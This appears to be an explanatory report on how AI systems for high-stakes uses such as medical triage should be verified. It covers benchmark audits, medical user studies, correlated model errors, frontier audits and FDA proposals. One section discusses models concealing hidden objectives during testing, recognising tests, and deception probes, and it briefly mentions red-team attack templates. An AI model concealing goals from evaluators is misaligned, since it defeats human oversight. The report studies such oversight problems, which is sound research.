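All eleven benchmarks scored zero on helping the user check the answer, such as by stating uncertainty or citing sources. Only τ-bench got a point for user control over the process, which it covered partially. The four interactive benchmarks mostly covered different features, so a developer can't combine them into one measure of interaction. Realistic data did not guarantee a realistic test. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena but scored 1 point in total against Chatbot Arena's 4, and WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations but grades a single response.

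The coders later added five more benchmarks, including HELM and SafetyBench, and all sixteen scored zero on helping users check answers. The audit is good evidence that published scores provide little information about use. It is weaker evidence that only builders can provide it, because Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that the missing measure could be added to existing benchmarks such as MT-Bench. They also accept that they drew their eight features from research on human–computer interaction, and that another starting point would have produced a different audit.

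They then tested whether a builder's prompt can supply what the benchmarks ignore. Three models answered medical, legal and technical questions under four different prompts, and coders who didn't know which prompt was in use graded the 180 transcripts. The table gives the average score, out of 2, for helping the user check the answer when the question was vague:

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
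|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Clarify the request first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan first | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State uncertainty, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last prompt, which was written for this purpose, raised Claude's average score to the maximum, had no effect on GPT-4o's, and left Llama's lower than with no special prompt. Each average rests on only 12 answers, but the contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is too large to attribute to chance. A builder therefore depends heavily on the model it uses, and can't assume that its safeguards will still work if it switches to another.

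### Good scores and disappointing users

The most direct evidence for testing at the point of use comes from medicine, where researchers have compared how models perform alone with how people perform when using them.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical problems. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search, and collected 600 responses per group.

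When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

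The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out important symptoms, and users then failed to adopt many of the correct suggestions. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

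The usual substitutes for testing with people did not predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions when their users scored below 20% on the matching scenarios. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than real ones, and how often they named the right conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how often the human participants did.

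The models in the study date from 2024. A spokesperson for OpenAI, quoted in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), said that current ones are significantly better at health questions. That is surely true, and newer models may also be better at drawing out missing symptoms. But studies of clinicians suggest that a more capable model doesn't close the gap by itself:

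- Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had 101 US physicians write treatment plans for real cases that doctors had referred to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the physicians often left out good recommendations it had made, and they scored below many AI systems working alone.
- In *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, the model alone handled 21.3% of cases successfully from start to finish. Physicians using it managed 10.0%, and physicians without it 0.8%.
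- *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another randomised trial from 2026 in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, though again the combination did not clearly beat the AI alone.

Help from a model can also make people much more accurate. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

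So capable models made the public worse at naming conditions, physicians somewhat better and students much better. A high benchmark score would have suggested a benefit for all three groups. These results should also worry anyone who relies on human review as a safeguard. If physicians discard good advice, a nurse who reviews the triage tool's verdicts may overrule correct ones as well as wrong ones, and only a test with nurses would show how often each happens.

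Helping people to check an answer can also backfire. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI answer with its sources and let them reconsider. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians who saw no support for the AI in the cited sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. This is an association, because the groups were defined by the physicians' own judgement of the sources, and the numbers are small. Still, a benchmark that gave points for citing sources would not have detected this danger.

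A product's design matters even when the model stays the same. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five symptom checkers built on Google's Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked questions before settling on a diagnosis. The four that asked questions first were on average about 28% more accurate, judged against diagnoses that some participants had received from a clinician. A benchmark of Gemini could not have detected this difference, because all five used the same model. The study supports testing products, but it doesn't settle which company should do it, because Google made both the model and the symptom checkers.

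A test at the point of use can go wrong if it doesn't resemble actual use. An earlier study reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave that study's cases to six general models. On the four emergencies behind the 51.6% figure, the models underestimated urgency in 17% of answers in the original exam format. When the cases were reworded as a patient might put them, the models underestimated urgency in 50% of answers if they could answer freely and 21% if they had to reply with a single letter. In every free answer counted as a failure, the model advised seeing a doctor soon, typically the same day, which the graders placed one level below "emergency department now". The advice in most free answers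 also depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore recommend letting the model ask its questions and giving it scripted replies before grading its advice.

### Testing an application step by step

Many product builders can't run large user trials and need a method they can repeat whenever the product changes. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe one they developed at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

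The builder first lists risks from public catalogues and relevant laws, and asks how each could arise in the product. A maker of aerospace parts may not worry about hateful content but can't accept wrong technical answers, while a companion chatbot can occasionally get facts wrong but must not be hateful. Legal, product, technical and compliance staff then review the list. Goh and colleagues advise builders to focus on concrete, present-day harms and to separate two risks only if they need different remedies. Their own list covers undesirable content, specialised advice (legal, financial or medical) and political content. Builders run only the tests that fit their product, so the builder of a chatbot that teaches biology would skip those for medical advice.

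The next step is to write test prompts, each of which should target one risk in words a real user might choose. The set should vary in content, form and difficulty. GovTech's prompts include Singlish, the local form of English, because models trained mainly on Western text may miss its insults and slang. The testers send the prompts to the complete application, including its filters and any documents it uses, and examine only the output.

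Builders can test a model's responses without seeing its weights or training data, which partly answers the objection that they have access to neither. But looking only at inputs and outputs limits what a builder can learn about causes. If the triage tool gives a dangerous answer, the builder may not be able to tell whether its own prompt or the developer's training caused it.

The method scores answers largely by whether the application refused, because general filters for harmful text miss failures specific to a product, such as a refund chatbot that offers sympathetic advice about self-harm when its owner wants it to decline. A keyword search, a trained classifier or another language model identifies the refusals, and people check a sample of the results. The safety score is the share of prompts that got a safe response. Goh and colleagues set no pass mark, since acceptable risk differs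 between uses. They warn that a perfect score doesn't mean zero risk, and that an application with a poor score may still be fit for release if other measures, such as requiring users to log in, make attacks less likely.

GovTech tried the method on two chatbots intended for the public, with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones made by putting the basic prompts into known attack templates. The two chatbots responded quite differently. The tests exposed risks early enough for the teams to fix them before release, and a language model was the best judge of refusals. Goh and colleagues published no scores, so the trial shows that the method is practical but not how much safer it made the chatbots. The harder prompts are also weaker evidence than 33,600 independent tests would be, because each basic prompt has 21 variants. If the results within each set of variants had a correlation of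 just 0.1, the 33,600 prompts would be worth about 11,200 independent tests.

For triage, the larger problem is that refusing to answer can itself be a failure. Wu and colleagues found that more than 80% of the severe errors AI systems made in their cases were omissions, and that doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. A triage tool that declined every question would get a perfect safety score under GovTech's method. Goh and colleagues say their score doesn't measure usefulness, but in medicine a builder can't separate safety from usefulness and would need to test whether the advice is right.

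Many builders lack the skill or money for such work, though some of it is cheaper than one might expect. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total, excluding the doctors' time and the analysis. Shared tools also help. GovTech is building a central testing platform, Litmus, so that each team doesn't have to assemble its own tests, and open-source alternatives exist. Even with this help, a small company couldn't run the 300,000 triage tests in the earlier example.

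Shared tools also don't stop thousands of builders from repeating the same tests. If 450 builders each ran GovTech's basic prompts on products built on the same model, they would collect 720,000 answers, and many of the failures would come from faults that the developer could have found once. Some repetition is worthwhile, because each product's own prompts and filters change the results. But when one builder finds a fault in the model, the other 449 remain exposed to it unless somebody tells them.

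Goh and colleagues also warn that their approach, by helping builders take charge of safety, may inadvertently shift the burden of testing away from the companies that train frontier models. They intend their tests to "complement, not replace" those companies' own evaluations. Rules that bind only builders could shift the burden in the same way.

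## The case for verifying the model before anyone builds on it

The simplest reason to verify the model itself is that the developer can fix a shared fault once, before anyone builds on the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) compares foundation models with medical devices in the FDA's highest risk class and warns that a model with many products built on it could be a single point of failure. It proposes that regulators approve such models before sale, calling the model "the most obvious point at which risks can proliferate". High-risk products would also need their own approval.

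The developer also has access that builders lack. A builder that rents a model over the internet sees only its inputs and outputs. The developer has the weights, the training data and the versions saved during training, and it can run the model with its safeguards switched off. Testers need to switch them off because a refusal hides what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung add in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that a company that modifies a model may weaken the model's safeguards without noticing, because the company knows only part of how the developer made it.

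Some dangers arise outside any builder's product, so builders can't test for them. A thief who steals the weights can run the model without any builder's filters, and a developer may use a powerful model internally without ever selling it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside auditors cover both. It also argues that an audit of a company that builds on a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. Without that audit, the maker of the triage tool can show that its own prompts and filters work, but it has to take the developer's word about the model itself.

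### How often models fail together

People who worry about a single point of failure assume that products built on one model fail in the same cases. Researchers call this assumption the component-sharing hypothesis, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits a 2022 study by Bommasani and colleagues with important early evidence for it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors on a much larger scale. They took the answers that hundreds of models had given to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, and considered only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong:

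| Leaderboard | Models | Pairs chose the same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Two related models from Meta, one of which also handles images, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is roughly what one would expect from products with a common base. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9% of their shared errors.

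In the Hugging Face data, two models agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they had the same developer, and about 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. More accurate models agreed more often even when they shared neither. A builder that switches to another leading model to escape a fault may therefore find the same fault in the new one.

Other tasks give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's software experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 models. As in the original experiment, many programs failed together, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026).

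Researchers disagree about how much of this agreement needs explaining. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that models may agree because some questions are hard for all of them. When they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, any question that all of these models got wrong counted as hard, and the correlation disappeared. It came back as they added models from other companies. The method can therefore hide shared faults where the models are most alike.

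For a builder that wants a second model as a backup, it matters little why the models agree. Suppose 10% of triage cases are hard, and each of two models gets half of the hard cases wrong and all the others right. Each model then errs in 5% of cases. If their errors were independent across all cases, both would err in 0.25% of cases. If their errors are independent only within the hard cases, both err in 2.5%. A statistician who allowed for difficulty would find no excess agreement, yet the second model would be wrong in half of the cases the first gets wrong.

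Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used leading models as judges and found that the judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Developers that automate their testing face this problem as much as builders do.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a single algorithm that combines many can do at least as well as the many do separately. They consider algorithms for hiring, lending and criminal justice. If their argument also holds for language models, the risk that applications sharing a model will fail together is more a reason to test that model thoroughly than a reason for builders to use different ones.

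### What outside auditors would see and certify

A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose frontier AI auditing, where "frontier" means general models at most a year behind the best. Independent experts with access to the developer's confidential information would check its claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

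The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are loose estimates:

| Level | Duration | What auditors would see | Example of a conclusion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | $300,000–$600,000 |
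| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions; staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the developer's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Everything about all models, including training data; internal messages about safety | The developer has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
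| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The developer complies with limits on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

A SIL reflects how much a safety function must reduce risk, whereas an AAL reflects how closely the auditors looked and how little they took on trust. Levels A and B in aviation software differ in the same way. At AAL-1 the auditors accept most of what the company tells them, and even at AAL-2 they are more likely to catch mistakes than fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-1 feasible immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought the two highest levels, which still needed research, might be ready in 2027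 if investment began soon.

Auditing the model is cheap for each product that benefits. A $1 million audit of a model that serves the triage tool and 450 minor products would cost about $2,200 per product. Hospitals and utilities could also rely on the findings instead of each assessing the model themselves, which few have the expertise to do.

An audit can go out of date quickly, though. If the developer keeps the same weights but relaxes a filter or connects a new tool, the findings may no longer apply to what customers get. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. Auditors may also examine a company's best-known system while a riskier version is in use elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine the whole company, and that findings be withdrawn once their assumptions no longer hold.

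Brundage and colleagues warn that components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Auditing the developer can't fully solve this, because a company building on the model is often the one that combines them. Their proposal leaves out companies that only build on other companies' models, and they want separate assessments of how systems behave in particular high-risk settings.

### Changes made after release

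Builders can also change a model in ways that invalidate the developer's verification. Fine-tuning may weaken its safeguards, even by accident, and other changes make it more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study of cheap improvements to finished models. Most of these improvements raised benchmark scores more than training with five times the computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

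Lawmakers could respond by regulating the companies that modify models, by requiring developers to guard against harmful modifications, or by issuing guidance and clarifying who is liable. Williams and colleagues expect that lawmakers will need to impose duties on developers. For example, a developer might have to build in safeguards or restrict which changes its customers can make. Both are easier for a developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers than for one that publishes them.

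Williams and colleagues are cautious about regulating everyone who modifies a model, partly because there are so many of them. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 during 2023. The companies and individuals who modify models differ too much for one set of rules, and many can't see enough of the model to find or fix the risks they create. Regulation would also burden small firms most and could discourage useful products. Williams and colleagues would ideally regulate a company that modifies a model only if its changes are likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and the extra duties would meaningfully reduce that risk.

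Relying on developers has drawbacks too. They might forbid harmless changes to protect themselves, and if their precautions failed, a regulator with no power over the modifying company couldn't intervene directly. The size of the problem is uncertain, since Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of modifications causing harm. Their article excludes companies that use an unmodified model for a specific purpose, so its case for restraint doesn't extend to a triage tool built on one.

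### What developers do now

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded these documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so most developers could improve a great deal by copying one another.

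Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. This is a serious omission, because the engineering methods for deciding how much testing is enough start from a tolerable rate of harm. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many commitments use phrases like "may consider", so it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

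The grades measure what companies promised in writing, and companies may do more or less than they promised. The grades also involve judgement, and Stelling and colleagues used a grading scheme that one of them had helped write. Still, they published a score and their reasons for every company on every criterion, so anyone can check them.

In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that by the end of the month they would hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By the same date they are to form internal safety teams and announce a plan for technical controls that should stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

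The agreement is voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The listed commitments also don't specify what the auditors may see. A company could apparently keep its promise with an audit at any of the four assurance levels, or with something less thorough than AAL-1.

### What tests of the model leave out

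Some safety claims can't be verified with ordinary tests, however many a developer runs. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a certain capability, or how biased its answers are. But they argue that such tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Recent models often infer that they may be in a test, so the problem isn't just theoretical. The rule of three doesn't help here, since it assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

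Seth and Sankarapu examined seven laws and policy documents closely, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. Each involved at least one kind of claim that outside verifiers could not check with the access they usually get. Seth and Sankarapu call this shortfall the audit gap.

Looking inside the model may narrow the gap. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect, for instance, whether it is being deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which such probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Even a 1% rate may produce too many false alarms for routine monitoring. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe checking a million responses would detect at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest ones.

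Seth and Sankarapu concede that methods of this kind are not yet mature enough to settle the question, but they want developers to include these methods in the pre-release access that some outside testers already receive. Most builders couldn't run a probe because they don't have the model's weights. The weakness of behavioural tests is therefore a reason to give auditors deeper access to the model, not to leave the search for hidden objectives to builders.

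Another objection is that a developer can't foresee every use. It can still find faults that affect most products, but its general tests reveal little about a particular critical use. The comparison with medical devices is also weakest on this point, because the FDA mostly assesses safety and effectiveness in narrow contexts, as the Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges.

Current evaluations also concentrate on catastrophic misuse. Stelling and colleagues found that safety frameworks tend to focus on predefined dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues count false medical information among the failures developers need to prevent, but a hospital couldn't learn from any of their four example conclusions whether a model overlooks heart attacks. The emphasis on misuse is partly reasonable. Someone who wants help with a weapon doesn't need a triage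 tool, so builders are unlikely to test for that danger if the developer doesn't. But a water utility that took "audited" to mean "safe for dosing advice" would make the same mistake as a carmaker that relies on a "certified" part without checking the assumptions behind the certification.

Developers could make their tests more useful to such customers by reporting the result for each subject and the number of tests behind it. The maker of the triage tool could then see how few tests concerned triage and work out how many more to run itself.

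## The case for dividing the work: proposals in medical regulation

If developers reported their results subject by subject, they and the product builders could divide the work of verification according to the stakes. The FDA has described two nonbinding schemes in which the evidence it wants depends on how the AI is used. One is in a January 2025 draft on AI in drug applications, and the other is in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI.

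### AI that supports decisions about drugs

Drug companies use AI to produce some of the evidence they send to the FDA, for example to predict which patients will react badly to a treatment. The January 2025 draft sets out seven steps for deciding whether a model is credible enough for such a job. As Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* explains, it covers only models that support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company

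1. states the question that the model will help to answer
2. defines the *context of use*, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence bears on the question
3. assesses the risk of relying on the model
4. plans how to show that the model's output is credible in that context
5. carries out the plan
6. documents the results and any departures from the plan
7. decides whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

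The risk in step 3 combines *model influence*, which is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence*, which is how bad a wrong decision would be. In one FDA example, a drug has a life-threatening side effect. In earlier trials all participants stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, and the company now wants a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. Nothing else informs the choice, and a participant sent home by mistake could die, so the evidence for the model must be very thorough. In another example, a model checks from images whether each vial of an injectable drug holds the right volume. A wrong volume could also be dangerous, but the factory measures a sample of vials from every batch, so less depends on the model.

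A company whose model is found inadequate can test it more, improve it, or add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model. Adding evidence works like the mechanical limiter at the water plant.

The FDA wants companies to contact it early and agree on what they will do to show credibility, according to BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement*. The draft has no table that converts risk into a number of tests, and it leaves every step to the drug company. An outside developer whose foundation model the company uses has no separate duties. The FDA took comments for 90 days, but the draft was apparently still not final in August 2026, when the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* referred to it as draft guidance.

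### Two axes for medical devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA applied a similar idea to medical devices in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance. It changes no policy, sets no expectations for the evidence companies must submit, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. Formal rules could be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later.

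The paper contains a grid for judging the risk of each function of a device. One axis is what the function does:

- It gives information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease.
- It directs someone to act, for instance by telling a patient to seek emergency care.
- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely on its own.

The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, gives several of the FDA's examples:

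| | Milder consequences | More serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain; how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

A product builder can't make its device count as lower risk just by choosing careful words. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA sees advice as more directive the more specific and personal it is, even if it never contains the word "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A conversation can also start with general information and drift into instructions, so the FDA would consider how conversations are likely to develop.

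The FDA is considering whether the same output is riskier when it goes to a patient instead of a clinician, or to a generalist instead of a specialist, because the reader may be less able to spot a mistake. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, points out that a device that only reports a measurement can also be risky if nobody can tell whether the measurement is right.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, the activity axis represents probability, because a more independent device has less oversight to stop its errors. Suppose a triage tool gives one dangerous answer in 1,000, and a nurse who checks every answer catches three in four of the dangerous ones. One answer in 4,000 then harms a patient, compared with one in 1,000 without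 the nurse. The axis reflects this difference but not how often the tool itself errs, which the tests are meant to measure.

The grid also does not account for how widely a tool is used. A tool that ten clinics use has the same position as one that 10,000 use, though the second could do 1,000 times as much harm in a year. That is acceptable if the aim is to protect each patient equally well, but it matters more if the FDA has to decide how to divide its own reviewers' time.

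### Where the film feature and the triage tool belong

The film feature isn't on the grid because the FDA regulates medical devices, and suggesting films has no medical purpose. Its maker therefore doesn't have to give the FDA any evidence, whatever model it uses and however many medical questions that model could answer. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) describes AI devices that the agency does regulate, including software that finds tumours on scans and apps that help people manage diabetes. If film suggestions were on the grid, they would be in the corner with the least risk.

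Products nearer the boundary are harder to classify. In 2024, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives users personalised wellness advice, and said it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA, MedTech Dive reports. Covington criticises the discussion paper for not explaining which functions count as medical devices. That classification determines whether the grid applies, and it is especially important now that many people ask general chatbots about their symptoms.

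The triage tool sits at the severe end of the consequences axis because it may miss a heart attack. Its position on the other axis depends on what the hospital lets it do. If it suggests a priority to a nurse, it directs action. If it reorders the queue while a nurse watches, it acts under supervision. If it sends patients home and nobody checks, it acts on its own. The same model, with the same error rate, can therefore need a different amount of evidence in each case.

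A builder can reduce the burden of proof by limiting what the model does. Innolitics describes a device made by UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions and a clinician supervises. The builder then has to show that the model follows and explains the protocol properly, which is much easier than showing that it can make the medical decisions itself.

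Two manufacturers could place the same function differently on the two axes when a device is less clear-cut. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business federation, supports the axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but complains that neither companies nor FDA reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a device on them. The Chamber agrees that a disclaimer doesn't make advice less directive, but wants the FDA to explain what does, with worked examples from different areas of medicine.

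The Chamber also objects to treating every tool for patients as riskier. A tool that prepares someone for a future appointment is less dangerous than one that tells them to change their medication today, and the Chamber wants the grid to reflect the whole path from an output to a medical decision. This principle is reasonable and would lower the risk rating of many tools for patients, but not of a tool that patients use alone to decide whether to go to hospital. Chatbots didn't help people choose the right action in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, so the FDA has some reason to worry about what happens between the output and the decision.

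### Testing the device instead of the model

The grid would determine how much evidence a manufacturer needs, and the FDA would require that evidence to cover the finished device as people will use it. Results for the foundation model alone are unlikely to be enough, according to Wilson Sonsini.

Nobody can test every conversation that a patient might have with such a device. The FDA proposes an approach modelled on the training of doctors, who aren't tested on every possible case either. They take exams, then practise under supervision, and are reassessed later. A device would similarly go through *benchmarking*, which means standard tests outside patient care, and then *clinical confirmation* in real or realistic conditions.

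The FDA suggests ten things to benchmark, from which a manufacturer would choose according to the device's purpose and risk. Innolitics lists them with what each would involve. In plainer words they are:

| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Keeping to its purpose when users try to manipulate it, without refusing proper requests |
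| Safety | Admitting uncertainty and deferring to a clinician |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, including current guidelines and drug interactions |
| Clinical proficiency | Asking follow-up questions and not settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculations, such as doses that depend on weight |
| Clinical proficiency | Communicating clearly without encouraging blind trust |
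| Generalisability | Giving consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions |
| Generalisability | Performance across different groups, dialects and levels of literacy |
| Devices that act in several steps | Planning safely, noticing when a tool fails, and stopping for a human before an irreversible step |

Refusing a proper request counts as a failure here, unlike in GovTech's tests. Sending everyone to the emergency department is also a failure, because it exposes people to unnecessary care and takes staff away from patients who need them. A triage tool therefore needs at least two pass marks, one for missed emergencies and one for false alarms.

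The comparison with doctors has limits. A medical exam is informative partly because examiners know what people who pass it can usually do. Passing shows less about a model, because the exam scores of the models Bean and colleagues tested did not predict how well people did when using them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a related objection to talk of "competency" and would prefer tests of the particular tasks a device has to perform. Such tests would also prevent a manufacturer from hiding a weak result on heart attacks in a good average across all of medicine.

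Manufacturers would fix the tests, scoring rules and pass marks in advance. The experts who judge the answers would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. An AI model could judge the answers instead if it met the same expectations, which would save clinicians a great deal of time. But even a model from another company may share the device's mistakes, as Kim and colleagues showed. The manufacturer would therefore need clinicians to check some of the AI judge's verdicts, including cases it passed, to find these shared mistakes.

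Another problem with public benchmarks is that a model may have seen the questions during training. The FDA is asking whether qualified third parties could keep secret test sets, run some of the tests or supply the expert judges. A shared secret test set would spare each manufacturer the cost of writing its own. Reviewers could also compare scores across manufacturers, which Innolitics considers a major attraction.

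### Five ways to confirm the results

Good benchmark results may not carry over to a busy hospital, so the FDA describes five kinds of clinical confirmation. It says that not every device would need a study that follows patients. Innolitics lists the five in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients to the device. Each would leave something untested in a triage tool:

| Method | How it works | What it would leave untested |
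|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The tool processes what real patients wrote or said in the past | Past patients can't answer the tool's new questions |
| Shadow deployment | The tool runs during normal work, but its answers don't affect care | Nobody acts on the answers, so their effect on staff is unknown |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play the patients | Actors may describe symptoms more completely than patients do |
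| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the tool's output on real cases | Their judgement may differ from what later happens to the patient |
| Prospective study | Researchers plan a study and follow what happens as people use the tool, sometimes in a randomised trial | Dangerous errors may be too rare to show up |

Wilson Sonsini notes that, for some devices, the FDA recognises the need to evaluate the clinician and the AI working together. If the triage tool is treated as less risky because the nurse checks its answers, the manufacturer should have to show that the check works. Shadow deployment can't show this, because the nurse never sees the tool's answers.

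For triage, it would be sensible to test the tool on past cases first, which takes few resources and endangers nobody, and fix the obvious failures. Shadow deployment would then show how the tool performs on the hospital's actual mix of patients. Finally, nurses would have to use it, at first with a second clinician checking every decision.

### How much evidence would be enough

Covington criticizes the discussion paper for not saying how much evidence each part of the grid requires, and adds that it is unclear how the grid relates to the three legal classes of medical device, which run from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). A manufacturer can work out that triage needs more evidence than advice about a rash, but not whether it needs ten times or a thousand times as much.

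Lenz raises the more basic problem that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary and whose components may keep changing. Manufacturers normally derive a pass mark from a device's requirements, and Lenz thinks the question of how to write them should come before any discussion of how to assess the device. The same difficulty kept aviation's methods from working on a foundation model, and it remains even after somebody has specified what the device is for. If the purpose is to "identify patients who need urgent care", for example, the builder still has to decide how many such patients the tool may miss.

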